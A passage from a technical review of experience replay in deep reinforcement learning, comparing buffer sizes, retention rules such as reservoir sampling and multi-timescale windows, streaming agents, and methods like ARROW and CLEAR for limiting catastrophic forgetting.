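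The drop from +28.7% to +18.3% in the last column is an exception to the benefit of newer data. It comes mainly from Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games with very few rewards. Agents that trained only on data from recent policies did not seem to find those rewards. Most other games improved with newer data. Fedus and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling their runs, and the overall drop was only about as large as that uncertainty, so the individual game results are more informative than the median.

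Old data may help in these two games by preserving rare successes. But both buffers hold 10 million transitions, so they cover the same number of environment steps, and the agent with older data makes ten times as many updates during that period. With uniform sampling and batches of 32, it would draw each rare success about 8 times before discarding it, compared with 0.8 times for the other agent. These figures are not exact because Rainbow samples surprising transitions more often, but more frequent replay could explain the advantage just as well as older data could.

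### Why n-step returns matter

Fedus and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in replay buffer capacity hardly affected DQN. Its median performance rose by 0.1% when they fixed the replay ratio and fell by 0.4% when they fixed the age of the oldest policy. Rainbow improved by 28.7% and 18.3%, respectively.

The version of Rainbow that Fedus and colleagues used adds four components to DQN: prioritized replay, three-step returns, the Adam optimizer, and C51, which predicts a distribution of returns instead of a single average. They added each component to DQN separately and removed each from Rainbow separately, then tested these variants on 20 games. The table shows how much each variant gained when its buffer grew from one million to 10 million transitions at a fixed replay ratio.

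| Component | Added to DQN | Removed from Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| Three-step returns | +24.8% | −2.3% |
| Prioritized replay | +1.5% | +17.3% |
| Adam | −0.6% | +27.0% |
| C51 | −3.0% | +26.6% |

Only three-step returns made a clear difference in both tests. This is surprising because a longer buffer contains data from older policies, which should increase the bias of uncorrected n-step returns. Fedus and colleagues also trained agents entirely on 200 million stored frames of another DQN agent's play. Even then, multi-step returns consistently improved performance.

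N-step returns may help DQN benefit from a larger buffer by making training more stable. They multiply the network's own estimate by γ^n instead of γ, so errors in that estimate have less influence. To test this, Fedus and colleagues gave one-step DQN the same smaller multiplier. It still gained nothing from a larger buffer, so the smaller multiplier probably does not explain the effect.

Another possibility is that a larger buffer offsets the extra noise in n-step returns. The sum of several rewards varies more than a single reward, and the contents of a small buffer can change quickly as the policy changes. Fedus and colleagues tested this by turning off "sticky actions", a setting that makes the game randomly repeat the agent's previous action. With less randomness, the gains from a larger buffer were consistently smaller, and the difference grew with the number of steps in the return.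 But the agents still benefited from a larger buffer, so noise is only part of the explanation.

### Why the two studies disagree

Zhang and Sutton found that large buffers could prevent learning, while Fedus and colleagues found that they helped Rainbow and had almost no effect on DQN. The DQN result is the fairer comparison because DQN, like Zhang and Sutton's agents, uses one-step targets. This comparison removes much of the conflict, but large buffers could still do serious harm in one study and had almost no effect in the other.

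The tasks probably explain some of this difference. Zhang and Sutton's agents trained for fewer than a million steps, and the successful ones went from no skill to good performance in that time. A buffer of 100,000 transitions could therefore contain a lot of early, unskilled behavior. The Atari agents had far more situations to remember and trained for tens of millions of steps, so even a buffer of 10 million transitions covered only part of a run.

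Neither study fully isolates the effect of buffer length. Zhang and Sutton made one update per step, so lengthening the buffer also made its contents older and delayed the use of new data. Fedus and colleagues could hold the age of the data fixed only by changing how much experience the agent collected. No experiment can vary capacity while holding total experience, the number of updates and the age of the data fixed, because those three quantities determine capacity.

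### Recent studies of buffer size

*Endpoint Replay* (Panahi, Ashrafi and Du, 2026) describes a first-in, first-out buffer of a million transitions as still a common choice. Its method tests whether an agent needs every transition in such a buffer or only a record that reaches equally far back. The method keeps the newest 10,000 transitions in full and replaces each older run of 10 steps with one entry containing the first state and action, the total discounted reward, and the last state and action.

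With 10,000 full transitions and 90,000 of these entries, the buffer uses a tenth of the usual storage but reaches back about 910,000 steps. On 12 Atari games, with ten runs each, it beat an ordinary buffer of a million transitions in six games, tied in one and did slightly worse in five. It also beat ordinary buffers of 100,000 transitions overall, both with and without 10-step returns. With only 10,000 entries for older data, it reached back about 110,000 steps and did slightly worse overall than the million-transition buffer. How far back the buffer reaches therefore seems to matter more than whether it stores every step, although the method's modified loss also contributed to the results.

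Panahi and colleagues also identified a problem with keeping isolated transitions. If the buffer contains a transition from state A to state B but none that starts in B or a similar state, no update corrects the network's value for B, even though the target for A depends on it. That value can drift as the network trains on other states. In Endpoint Replay, each entry normally begins where the previous one ended, so the agent also trains on the values it uses in its targets.

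One experiment used Pinball, a task in which the agent steers a ball around obstacles. Value networks were first trained on 1,000 transitions from a competent agent, then on about 100 entries. The value errors grew without limit when the entries were isolated transitions, but the networks learned accurate values when each entry covered 10 connected steps. Poor performance with a small sample of old data can therefore result from bad training targets produced by the sample, not only from forgetting.

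Two applied studies found that enlarging the replay buffer beyond a certain size stopped improving performance. *An Improved Deep Reinforcement Learning Control Strategy for Traction Dual Rectifiers* (2026), which trains a controller for train power converters, reports the worst results with 10,000 and 100,000 transitions. A million worked best, and 10 million and 100 million gave almost identical learning curves. Buffers that never fill during a run will behave alike. In *Decision-Driven Geosteering Under Uncertainty* (2026), which concerns steering a drill underground, a medium-sized buffer worked best, and the researchers chose 50,000 transitions. With the largest buffer, learning was smoothest but the agent adapted more slowly.

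### Thousands of environments at once

When more simulations run in parallel, a buffer of fixed size holds a shorter history of each one. If 1,000 simulated robots share a million slots, the buffer holds the last 1,000 steps of each. With 2,000 robots, it holds 500 steps of each, or half of a 1,000-step episode. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *FastTD3*, therefore set a fixed number of slots per environment. They found that more slots per environment improved performance but used more graphics memory.

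*FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared buffer sizes on four robot tasks, using 1,024 environments. Performance improved as the buffer grew to 10 million transitions. A buffer of 50 million slowed learning because the agent drew recent, high-quality data less often, but it could reach slightly higher final performance with enough training. The paper's main simulated robot experiments lasted 50 million steps, so a buffer of that size would have discarded nothing.

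These buffers are large, but their contents are relatively recent when age is counted in updates. FlashSAC makes two updates for every 1,024 new transitions, so the oldest data in a buffer of 10 million transitions are only about 19,500 updates old, compared with 250,000 for DQN. With batches of 2,048, the agent still draws each transition four times on average. Kim and colleagues chose a large buffer partly to prevent catastrophic forgetting of rare but important situations. Their comparison of buffer sizes is consistent with that aim, but it measures overall performance, not whether the agent remembers those situations.

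Parallel environments can also reduce the need for a long buffer. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) describes an on-policy agent that was competitive with FastTD3 while storing much less data. When the researchers cut FastTD3's buffer to a similar size, its performance fell sharply, but a smaller buffer barely affected the on-policy agent. How much data an agent needs to store therefore depends on its learning algorithm as well as on how many environments it runs.

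On-policy agents can also use a longer buffer to train only the network that estimates values. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this in three small games with hidden information. Storing up to 64 batches of experience instead of one did not reduce performance.

### Learning without a replay buffer

Streaming agents train on each transition once, as it arrives. The earliest reinforcement learning algorithms worked this way, but the approach was unreliable with deep networks. In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024, substantially revised in 2026), Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues tested how much standard algorithms depend on stored data. They trained DQN on 58 Atari games and SAC on 50 simulated control tasks, with buffers holding from one to a million transitions. They also varied how much data PPO collects between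 updates.

All three algorithms did poorly with little stored data and generally improved with more, though not with every increase. When the buffer held a single transition, their median performance was close to that of a random policy, even after the researchers chose the best of 30 configurations for each task.

Elsayed and colleagues' own agents, called Stream-X, need no replay buffer. They rescale observations and rewards, normalize the activity in each network layer, and start with most weights set to zero. Their optimizer limits how far each weight can move in one update, so a single unusual transition cannot cause a huge change. The agents also use eligibility traces, which are running sums of recent gradients that let a new prediction error adjust the values of earlier states.

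One of these agents, Stream-SARSA, had a median score of 0.975 on Atari, where 0 means random play or worse and 1 is the best result from any method in the comparison. DQN scored 0.662 with a buffer of a million transitions and less than 0.001 with a buffer of one. On the control tasks, another agent, Stream-RAC, scored 0.519. SAC with a buffer of one transition scored 0.044, but taking the better of standard SAC and PPO on each task gave a median of 1.

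A deep network can therefore learn many fixed tasks without replaying old data. With the settings used here, a gradient's contribution to the traces halves about every three steps, so the traces are not a substitute for a long memory. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the optimizer may reduce interference by limiting each update, but they did not test this directly. Their agents differ from standard ones in several other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the buffer.

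*Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops the approach further by choosing each step size to produce an intended change in the network's output. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) notes, however, that some robot tasks, such as walking on four legs and handling objects, remain difficult and inefficient to learn from scratch by streaming.

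### Too many updates on early data

A long buffer cannot protect an agent from training too much on its first few experiences, because at that stage the agent has nothing else to replay. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) demonstrates this with an extreme test in which an agent collected 100 transitions, made 100,000 updates on them, and then resumed normal training. The agent had not recovered even after almost a million new transitions. Such an agent can also act poorly and collect worse data, which makes recovery harder.

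High replay ratios create a milder version of this problem. At a ratio of 10, an agent makes 10,000 updates while collecting its first 1,000 transitions, compared with 250 at a ratio of 0.25. Some agents in the study by Fedus and colleagues had replay ratios of up to 250, so repeated training on early data may have contributed to their very poor results.

The harm here is mainly a loss of plasticity. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that researchers used to explain this loss by overfitting to early data, but now focus on measurable changes in the network, such as units that stop responding, weights that grow too large, and less varied internal representations.

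High replay ratios are not always harmful. Seo and colleagues found that more updates per step tended to make FastTD3 learn more from the same amount of experience, although training took longer. Even their higher settings, typically two to eight updates per 128 to 4,096 environment steps, were low compared with those of other agents, and they suggest that this reduced the risk of early overfitting.

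### What scores on one task show about forgetting

An agent's average score depends mostly on the situations it meets often, so the score may barely change when the agent loses a rarely used skill. Suppose an agent earns 100 points on average, plus another 100 in the 2% of games where it reaches a bonus level. If it completely forgets how to play that level, its average falls from 102 to 100, a drop that normal variation between runs could easily hide. The loss may matter much more later if the agent learns to reach the level in every game.

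Agents with different buffer sizes can also have similar scores but different weaknesses. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares DQN agents with buffers of 100 to a million transitions in a game that involves hitting bricks. Among agents that performed similarly, buffer size affected how much they attended to the bricks and how well they coped when the researchers changed the bricks' appearance. The effect was weaker for a related algorithm, QR-DQN.

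When a longer buffer raises an agent's score, the cause may be more varied training data or less noisy targets rather than less forgetting. Forgetting can also change while the score stays constant, because better retention could offset slower learning from new data. To measure forgetting within one task, researchers would need to test the agent repeatedly on a fixed set of situations from earlier in training, including ones it no longer visits.

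An experiment by Elsayed and colleagues shows why such tests would help even when conditions change. They trained a simulated four-legged robot on a floor that alternated between high and low friction every 2 million steps. SAC with a buffer of one million transitions learned to walk on the first floor, but its performance collapsed after the first switch and stayed low. Outdated data cannot fully explain the poor performance, because the buffer held only data from the current floor during the second half of each period. Smaller buffers helped at times, but none of the seven sizes they tried restored lasting performance.

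Stream-AC, a streaming agent, recovered after each switch between floors and generally did better each time a floor returned. The researchers could not tell whether it remembered how to walk on that floor or relearned quickly. Saving a copy of the agent just before each switch and testing it on both floors with learning turned off would help tell which.

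## Keeping older experience within a fixed memory budget

A first-in, first-out window eventually discards all records of situations the agent no longer meets. Other rules for choosing what to discard can keep some records from the agent's whole history in the same amount of memory, but they leave less room for recent ones.

### Reservoir sampling

Reservoir sampling keeps a uniform random sample of everything the agent has experienced, and it works without knowing how long training will last. With N slots, the procedure is:

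1. Store the first N transitions.
2. When a later transition arrives, as number t, store it with probability N/t. Otherwise discard it immediately.
3. To make room for a stored transition, overwrite one of the N slots at random.

After the t-th transition arrives, every transition so far has the same probability, N/t, of being in the buffer. Step 2 gives the newest transition this probability. An older transition was in the buffer with probability N/(t − 1) before this arrival. If it was there, the new transition overwrites it with probability N/t × 1/N = 1/t, so it stays with probability (t − 1)/t. Multiplying N/(t − 1) by (t − 1)/t gives N/t.

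Isele and Cosgun (2018), in *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning*, use an equivalent method that gives each transition a random number and keeps the N transitions with the highest numbers. The numbers don't depend on when a transition was collected, so the method doesn't favor any period of training.

The table compares the two kinds of buffer after 10 million steps, with a capacity of one million transitions each.

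| | FIFO window | Reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| Average age of the contents | 0.5 million steps | 5 million steps |
| Age of the oldest transition | 1 million steps | Nearly 10 million steps |
| Share from the last million steps | 100% | 10% |
| Share from the first million steps | 0% | 10% |

If an agent has trained for equally long on k tasks, each task fills about 1/k of the reservoir. The reservoir keeps data from every task, but each new task starts with a tiny share. Halfway through the tenth task, that task makes up 0.5/9.5, or about 5%, of the stored data.

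A reservoir also makes the agent train on some transitions far more often than others. In a FIFO window, each transition is drawn ρB times on average, where ρ is the replay ratio and B is the batch size. In a reservoir, a transition collected at step s is drawn an average of ρB/t times at each later step t, which adds up to about ρB × ln(T/s) by the end of training at step T. With DQN's settings, ρB is 8. In a run of 10 million steps, a transition from step 1 million would be drawn about 18 times on average, and one from step 9 million only 0.8 times. About 89% of the transitions collected around step 9 million would never enter the buffer.

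A reservoir is also slow to replace outdated records. In the earlier example, an action's reward dropped from 1 to 0, and an agent with a FIFO window of a million transitions needed 400,000 steps to start preferring an alternative worth 0.6. With a reservoir, the old records' share after k further steps is s/(s + k), where s is the step at which the reward changed. The agent switches when this share falls below 0.6, which happens once k passes two-thirds of s. The delay is about 670,000 steps if the change comes after a million steps, and 6.7 million if it comes after 10 million. Because the delay grows the longer the agent has been running, researchers usually combine a reservoir with a short window of recent data.

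### Four rules for long-term storage

Isele and Cosgun compared reservoir sampling with three other rules, using a simulated car that had to get through intersections safely. The car could go or wait. Its five tasks were to turn right, turn left, turn left across two lanes, drive straight on, and cross a six-lane road. It trained on one task after another, with 10,000 transitions from each, in an order the researchers picked because it produced forgetting.

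One network with an unlimited buffer did better than separate networks that had each trained on a single task for just as long, but it forgot earlier tasks when the buffer was a FIFO window of 1,000 transitions.

Isele and Cosgun then added a long-term store to a small FIFO window. The window ensured that the agent had a chance to train on all its new experience. An agent with only the long-term store performed acceptably but not as well. They tried four rules for filling the store:

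- **Surprise** keeps the transitions with the largest prediction errors, measured as the gap between the Q-learning target and the network's estimate.
- **Reward** keeps the transitions followed by the largest total discounted reward, whether positive or negative.
- **Distribution matching** is reservoir sampling.
- **Coverage** discards transitions that have many close neighbors in the store, which spreads the remaining ones over the states the agent has visited.

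The agent still forgot earlier tasks when it chose which experience to store based on surprise or reward. When it used distribution matching or coverage, it didn't forget them and performed almost as well as the agent with an unlimited buffer. Distribution matching was slightly better and more stable than coverage. Although the results come from only three runs, the two pairs of rules clearly differ.

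Isele and Cosgun think the surprise rule failed because it keeps transitions with large errors, which come from things the network has not learned. Transitions from a mastered skill produce small errors, so the rule discards the data that would preserve the skill. Keeping the transitions with the smallest errors did not work well either. The reward rule may have failed because it stored rewarding moments without the steps that led to them.

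Distribution matching also performed best in a four-room grid world and in an image-classification test, where a network learned the ten handwritten digits two at a time. Surprise worked relatively well on the digits, but coverage did worse than usual, probably because it is hard to choose a good measure of distance between images.

A random sample represents each task in proportion to the time spent on it, which may not match the task's importance. In another experiment, the car trained on 2,000 transitions of right turns and then 25,000 of crossing the six-lane road. Right turns would make up about 7% of a random sample. The coverage rule kept more of them, and the agent remained better at turning right than it did with random sampling, while crossing the road about equally well. LoFo, the local-forgetting buffer described earlier, also spreads its records over different states.

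### Early experience in control tasks

Old experience can matter even when an agent has only one task, because agents usually explore less as they improve. In *The importance of experience replay database composition in deep reinforcement learning* (2015), de Bruin, Kober and colleagues studied an agent learning to swing up a pendulum. According to a summary by Kaplanis and colleagues, keeping older experience along with the newest could improve performance, particularly when the buffer was small.

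A later study by de Bruin, Kober and colleagues (2018), *Experience Selection in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control*, shows how the forgetting happens in an agent learning to raise a pendulum. The motor is too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the agent has to swing it to one side first to build momentum. The agent used DDPG, an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions, with a FIFO window of 10,000 transitions, or 50 episodes. The researchers reduced its random exploration to a tenth of the original level over the first 500 episodes.

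After 100 episodes in one run, the agent could swing the pendulum up in either direction. By episode 390, it had settled on one direction. The replay window contained little experience of anything else, and the agent could no longer swing the pendulum up the other way. Its preferred direction then changed several times in quick succession. By episode 507, it could no longer balance the pendulum at all.

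A reservoir of 10,000 transitions prevented this and worked as well as keeping every transition. But in a second task, where the agent had to position a steel ball on a track by controlling four electromagnets, a FIFO window of 10,000 transitions beat every rule that kept older experience. A network with more than 40 times as many parameters also did better with the window, so limited network capacity does not seem to explain the result.

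De Bruin and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily a policy generalizes. The pendulum task is symmetrical, so what the network learns about one part of it can help with another. The magnets' force changes sharply with the ball's position, so the network's estimates have to be very accurate where the ball actually goes. Fitting them to many other positions as well may make them less accurate where that accuracy is needed.

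To test this, the researchers replaced some of the transitions in a FIFO window with artificial ones that started from random states, using the simulator to calculate what would happen next. This made learning much more stable on the pendulum, especially with small buffers, but significantly worse on the magnet task. The artificial transitions were not old, so the variety of the data seems to matter more than its age. Keeping them in the buffer for longer usually made little difference.

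The best rule can change even within one task. When the magnet agent had to make 200 decisions per second instead of 50, the FIFO window went from the best rule to the worst, while the reservoir did well. At the higher rate, 10,000 transitions cover 12.5 episodes instead of 50. This shorter history probably explains only part of the change, since each action also has a smaller effect. Storing only some of the transitions to compensate for the higher rate improved performance, but it remained below its level at the lower rate.

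FIFO windows and reservoirs performed about equally well on six simulated robots whose exploration was never reduced. Of all the retention rules, reservoir sampling lost the most performance when the buffer was too small. A reservoir's contents change little after early training, so they may not adequately cover the states that a good policy visits later.

De Bruin and colleagues suggest first training an agent that keeps all its experience, then setting the buffer capacity to roughly the number of steps that agent took to reach 90% of its final performance. This rule of thumb gave 84,000 transitions for the magnet task, and they chose 42,000 after some further tuning.

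Storing transitions by surprise produced the highest or nearly the highest peak performance on all six robots. This is consistent with the driving experiment, because peak performance on one task does not measure whether an agent remembers earlier ones. Surprise is a weaker criterion when sensors or motors are noisy, because noise also causes prediction errors. In a noisy version of the pendulum task, the position readings in training batches were about 8% noisier on average when the agent stored transitions by surprise than when it stored those with the most exploration.

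Surprise may be more useful outside reinforcement learning. *SuRe* (2025), a method for training language models on a sequence of tasks, stores the texts to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Its rationale is that surprising material is harder to learn and easier to forget, whereas Isele and Cosgun treat surprise as a sign that the network has not learned the material. Both could be right, because a text or a labeled image provides a fixed correct answer, while an error in Q-learning may come from a moving target or a chance event. Surprise did relatively well on handwritten digits, which fits this explanation.

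### A chain of windows

A reservoir combined with a short window covers the very recent past and the whole of training, but gives no special weight to anything in between. Kaplanis and colleagues designed the multi-timescale replay buffer for environments that change at an unknown speed. It also imitates human memory, in which forgetting is fast at first and then gradually slows.

Their buffer of one million transitions is a chain of 20 FIFO windows with 50,000 slots each. New transitions enter the first window. When a transition reaches the end of a window, it moves on to the next with probability 0.85. Otherwise it goes into an overflow buffer, which uses the memory the chain has not yet filled and shrinks to nothing as the chain fills. Once the chain is full, the agent discards any transition that does not move on.

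Only 85% of transitions reach the second window, 72% the third and 61% the fourth. Each window therefore fills more slowly than the one before it and covers a longer period. The first covers 50,000 steps and the last about 1.1 million. Kaplanis and colleagues give an informal argument that the probability of a transition lasting more than t steps is about

1 / (1 + ct), where c = (0.15/0.85)/50,000.

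For large t, this probability is roughly proportional to 1/t, so doubling a transition's age roughly halves the chance that it is still in the buffer. The table shows the probability, calculated from the formula, that a buffer of one million still contains a transition of the given age. The values are for 7 million steps into training, which is about how long the chain takes to fill.

| Age in steps | FIFO window | Reservoir | Chain of windows |
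|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 100% | 14% | 85% |
| 500,000 | 100% | 14% | 36% |
| 2 million | 0% | 14% | 12% |
| 5 million | 0% | 14% | 5% |

Kaplanis and colleagues tested the chain with SAC on two simulated robots, the two-legged runner HalfCheetah and the four-legged walker Ant. They compared it with a FIFO window, a reservoir, and a buffer that was half FIFO and half reservoir. The agents could observe the strength of gravity, so different gravity settings did not create conflicting tasks.

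They also tried a version of the chain with an added penalty that favors policies suited to the data in every window. The idea is that a policy that works on data from many periods is more likely to work in the future and less likely to need relearning.

Under fixed gravity, the FIFO window and the basic chain performed best, with similar final rewards. Keeping some older experience therefore neither helped nor visibly hurt performance. The version with the penalty did poorly.

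As described earlier, when gravity rose during the run, the FIFO agent did well under current gravity but worst across the five test settings. By the end of the 5 million steps, its window covered only the last million, which included just one of those settings. On HalfCheetah, the FIFO agent was best under current gravity, but the chain with the penalty did best across the settings, followed by the basic chain. On Ant, both chains matched the FIFO agent under current gravity, and the basic chain and the reservoir tied for the best average across the settings.

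Gravity then fluctuated in three cycles of 4 million steps each, so the FIFO window held only a quarter of a cycle. The agents differed less here, perhaps because each gravity setting kept returning. The agent with the chain and the penalty performed best on HalfCheetah by a very small margin, and the agent with the basic chain performed best on Ant. On HalfCheetah, the FIFO agent's skill at each setting rose and fell with the current gravity throughout training. The agent with the chain and the penalty had similar dips, but they became much shallower over time, which suggests it was gradually retaining more.

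The basic chain came first or second on both measures in every test, so it seems a reasonable choice when the speed of change is unknown. Its advantage over a simple mixture of window and reservoir is less certain because each result averages only three runs. The chain also never filled completely in the tests with fixed and rising gravity, where about a tenth of the memory would still have belonged to the overflow buffer after 5 million steps.

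### Half window, half reservoir

In the largest of these comparisons, Samuel Kessler and colleagues introduced Continual-Dreamer in 2023 and used it to compare selective replay methods on the world-model agent DreamerV2. Kessler's group had previously found that DreamerV2 could forget less if its FIFO buffer was kept from one task to the next. But approaches like this often store millions of images, so Alyahya and colleagues looked for a way to get similar protection with less memory.

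The agent ARROW is a version of DreamerV3 with a different buffer. DreamerV3 keeps its latest 524,288 observations in a FIFO window. ARROW splits the same amount of memory equally between a FIFO window and a reservoir of 512 chunks, each containing 512 consecutive observations. It selects these chunks with random numbers, as Isele and Cosgun did. To train the world model, ARROW draws each batch from either the window or the reservoir, with equal probability. The policy trains only on experience that the world model generates.

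Alyahya and colleagues trained both agents on six Atari games and on six versions of CoinRun, a platform game. The CoinRun versions differ in their graphics and camera position, so skills can carry over from one to the next. The agents trained on each set in a default order, in reverse order, and in two cycles with half as much training per visit. The table gives the median of five runs. As before, a score of 0 matches random play and 1 matches ARROW's single-game level.

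| Games and order | Forgetting: ARROW | Forgetting: DreamerV3 | Final average: ARROW | Final average: DreamerV3 | Forward transfer: ARROW | Forward transfer: DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, default | 0.115 | 2.263 | 0.553 | −0.029 | −0.190 | 0.612 |
| Atari, reversed | 0.264 | 0.893 | 0.811 | 0.012 | −0.092 | −0.299 |
| Atari, two cycles | 0.081 | 1.121 | 0.689 | 0.014 | −0.335 | −0.342 |
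| CoinRun, default | 0.154 | 0.416 | 0.672 | 0.847 | 0.257 | 0.503 |
| CoinRun, reversed | −0.062 | 0.340 | 1.121 | 0.888 | 0.449 | 0.578 |
| CoinRun, two cycles | 0.023 | 0.184 | 1.158 | 0.535 | 0.205 | 0.230 |

In the two-cycle runs, forgetting is the drop in score between the agent's two visits to a game, and forward transfer is measured only in the first cycle. A forward transfer of −0.190 means that the agent's average score during training was 19% lower than that of an agent trained on that game alone.

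On Atari, DreamerV3 ended up at about the level of random play in all three task orders, while ARROW kept most of what it had learned. The forgetting figures for the default order exaggerate this contrast because DreamerV3 had a much higher score to lose. Adding forgetting to the final average gives the average score at the end of each game's own training, which was about 2.2 for DreamerV3 and 0.7 for ARROW. DreamerV3 lost practically all of that score, and ARROW lost about 17% of it.

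Much of DreamerV3's high score may come from one game, Frostbite. Alyahya and colleagues note that it played this game unusually well, and the score that counts as 1 there is only about 298 points. Frostbite could also explain DreamerV3's high forward transfer in the default order, since ARROW had better forward transfer when the order was reversed. It is therefore uncertain how much, if at all, the reservoir hinders new learning on Atari. On CoinRun, DreamerV3 had higher forward transfer in all three orders, though only slightly higher in the first of the two cycles.

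In the default CoinRun order, DreamerV3 forgot more than ARROW but still finished with a higher average (0.847 compared with 0.672). DreamerV3 had learned each version better initially, and training on one version probably helped it retain skills for similar ones. The interquartile ranges overlap, at 0.753 to 0.862 for DreamerV3 and 0.559 to 0.867 for ARROW, so it is uncertain which agent does better on average. ARROW had the better worst-case accuracy.

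On Atari, ARROW's score after its second round of training on a game was typically about 2.5 times its score after the first, whereas DreamerV3's was only 0.73 times its earlier score. ARROW's improvement may partly reflect the extra training, since the first round lasted half the usual time, which was sometimes too short to learn a game.

Like ARROW, Drama has a world model and a replay buffer, and neither agent trains its policy directly on stored data. Drama forgot its parking skills, as noted earlier, but ARROW retained most of its skills. A world model can evidently help a policy retain skills, as long as the model keeps training on enough old experience.

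### How much of each game the buffers held

Training on each game lasted about 1.47 million observations, so DreamerV3's window could hold only about 36% of the data from one game. A little over a third of the way through training on a new game, the window contained nothing from earlier games. Keeping any data from the first game until the end of the sixth would have required about 14 times as much memory.

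The experiment therefore compares a reservoir with a window far too short to preserve old games. It shows that the rule for discarding data can matter a great deal when memory is scarce. Alyahya and colleagues did not vary the total memory, so their results do not show that a reservoir would beat a window long enough to cover all six games.

The FIFO half of ARROW's memory could hold only 18% of the experience from one game. After six games, its reservoir held about 85 chunks from each, or some 44,000 observations. This was 3% of each game's experience, but it was enough to preserve most of the agent's skill. After 60 games, a reservoir of this size would hold only eight or nine chunks per game, and Alyahya and colleagues expect forgetting to return as tasks accumulate. ARROW also uses a fixed reward scale for each Atari game, taken from earlier single-game runs. An agent facing unknown tasks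 would not have those runs to draw on.

They also tested other ways of dividing the same memory. The results for Atari in the default order are:

| Share of memory in the reservoir | Forgetting | Forward transfer | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (DreamerV3) | 2.263 | 0.612 | −0.029 |
| 25% | 0.341 | −0.087 | 1.256 |
| 50% | 0.115 | −0.190 | 0.553 |
| 75% | 0.019 | −0.470 | 0.711 |

Adding a reservoir of any size made by far the largest difference. Across both sets of games, no split was consistently best, and the differences between splits were typically about as large as the variation between runs. Alyahya and colleagues conclude that having a reservoir matters more than its exact share of the memory. Forgetting in this table is an exception, because the ranges covering the middle half of the runs do not overlap. Here, a larger reservoir seemed to reduce forgetting, but the largest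 also slowed new learning.

The sampling rule may explain why the split made so little difference elsewhere. ARROW samples from its two buffers with equal probability, whatever their sizes. If the test kept this rule, half of the training batches came from the reservoir even when it had only a quarter of the memory. Changing the split would then have changed the variety of the old data, but not how often the agent trained on them. Varying variety and frequency separately would show which matters more.

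### Compressed and generated experience

An agent can also save memory by storing each experience in less detail, as Endpoint Replay does by reducing ten steps to one entry. *Map-based experience replay* (Hafez, Immisch and colleagues, 2023) instead merges similar states. Its buffer is a network of nodes, each representing a group of similar states. Links between nodes record the average action and reward for moving from one to another. When the agent reaches a state close enough to an existing node, the buffer shifts that node slightly toward the new state. Otherwise, it adds a new node.

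To produce a training example, the method picks a random node and follows one of its links, with probability proportional to how often the agent has made that move. The example may combine a state, an action and a next state that never occurred together, because all three can be averages.

Hafez and colleagues tested this with DDPG on simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of 100,000 steps per setting. On a pole-balancing task, with about 75% of an ordinary buffer's memory, performance stayed close to the ordinary buffer's. At 30%, performance fell, but by a smaller percentage than the memory, and at 15% it dropped sharply. On Reacher, a simple arm-control task, using 20% of the memory had no visible effect. On HalfCheetah, performance was significantly worse at 40%.

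The paper's conclusion reports memory savings of 40% to 80% with minor or disproportionately small losses, but its discussion more cautiously describes savings of 20% to 40% as feasible without much effect on performance. The method also took 2 to 22 times as long to run, because it has to search for the nearest node for each new state. Learning became less stable as Hafez and colleagues compressed the memory further, although they had expected the more varied training data to make it more stable.

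The method is meant to prevent catastrophic forgetting, but these experiments barely test whether it does. Each agent trained on a single task, and the ordinary buffer had room for a million transitions, so it never discarded anything in 100,000 steps. A fairer test would use a sequence of tasks and give both buffers the same limited memory.

Generated replay saves further memory by not storing most of the states. Hafez and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Li and colleagues that stores only the first state of each episode and the actions and rewards that followed. A learned model of the environment then generates the later states. A DQN agent trained on this generated experience and a short-term buffer of real data forgot less. It performed comparably to existing methods on sequences of tasks, including some in the strategy game StarCraft II, while using less memory.

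The savings can be large when each state is an image and each action a single number. But the model has to reconstruct every state from the one before, so its errors can build up over a long episode. The model is also a neural network, and if it forgets how an old environment works, the stored actions will no longer produce accurate experience.

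## Holding the network to its earlier behavior

Replay protects an old skill indirectly, by repeatedly retraining the network on it. Some methods protect it more directly by adding a penalty that grows as the network's outputs or weights move away from their earlier values. Several of these methods need little or no stored experience.

### CLEAR

CLEAR, Rolnick and colleagues' method for limiting forgetting, normally trains on equal amounts of new and replayed experience. The agent learns a policy and a value function from both, using V-trace to correct for the replayed experience having come from older policies. On replayed experience only, CLEAR adds two losses for behavioral cloning, which trains a policy to reproduce recorded action choices, in this case the network's own earlier ones.

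To make this possible, the agent stores more than the usual transition. At each step it also records the probabilities μ(a|h) that the network gave to each action, and the network's value estimate V_old(h), where h is the network's internal state. With π and V as the current policy and value function, the two losses are

policy cloning = Σ μ(a|h) log [μ(a|h) / π(a|h)], summed over the actions a,

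value cloning = (V(h) − V_old(h))².

The first is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the old and new probabilities match. Suppose the network used to steer left 80% of the time and right 20%. If it now gives each action 50%, the loss is 0.19. If it steers left only 1% of the time, the loss rises to 3.19, and the loss grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so the network cannot completely abandon an action it used to take. Both losses have small weights, 0.01 for the policy and 0.005 for the value, compared with 1 for the ordinary policy loss.

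Rolnick and colleagues tested CLEAR on the same repeating cycle of three DMLab tasks as before. The scores are again average rewards over the whole of training, from three runs:

| Training | Exploring for objects | Collecting in rooms | Rooms with keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in turn, without CLEAR | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |
| CLEAR, half new and half replayed | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |
| Same, without cloning | 28.66 | 7.79 | 16.63 |
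| CLEAR, 75% new | 30.28 | 7.83 | 17.86 |
| CLEAR, replayed data only | 31.09 | 7.48 | 13.39 |

A network trained on all three tasks at once scored 32.35 on the first task. Replay without cloning closed about 74% of the gap between sequential training and that score, and adding cloning raised this to 93%, so most of the protection came from replay.

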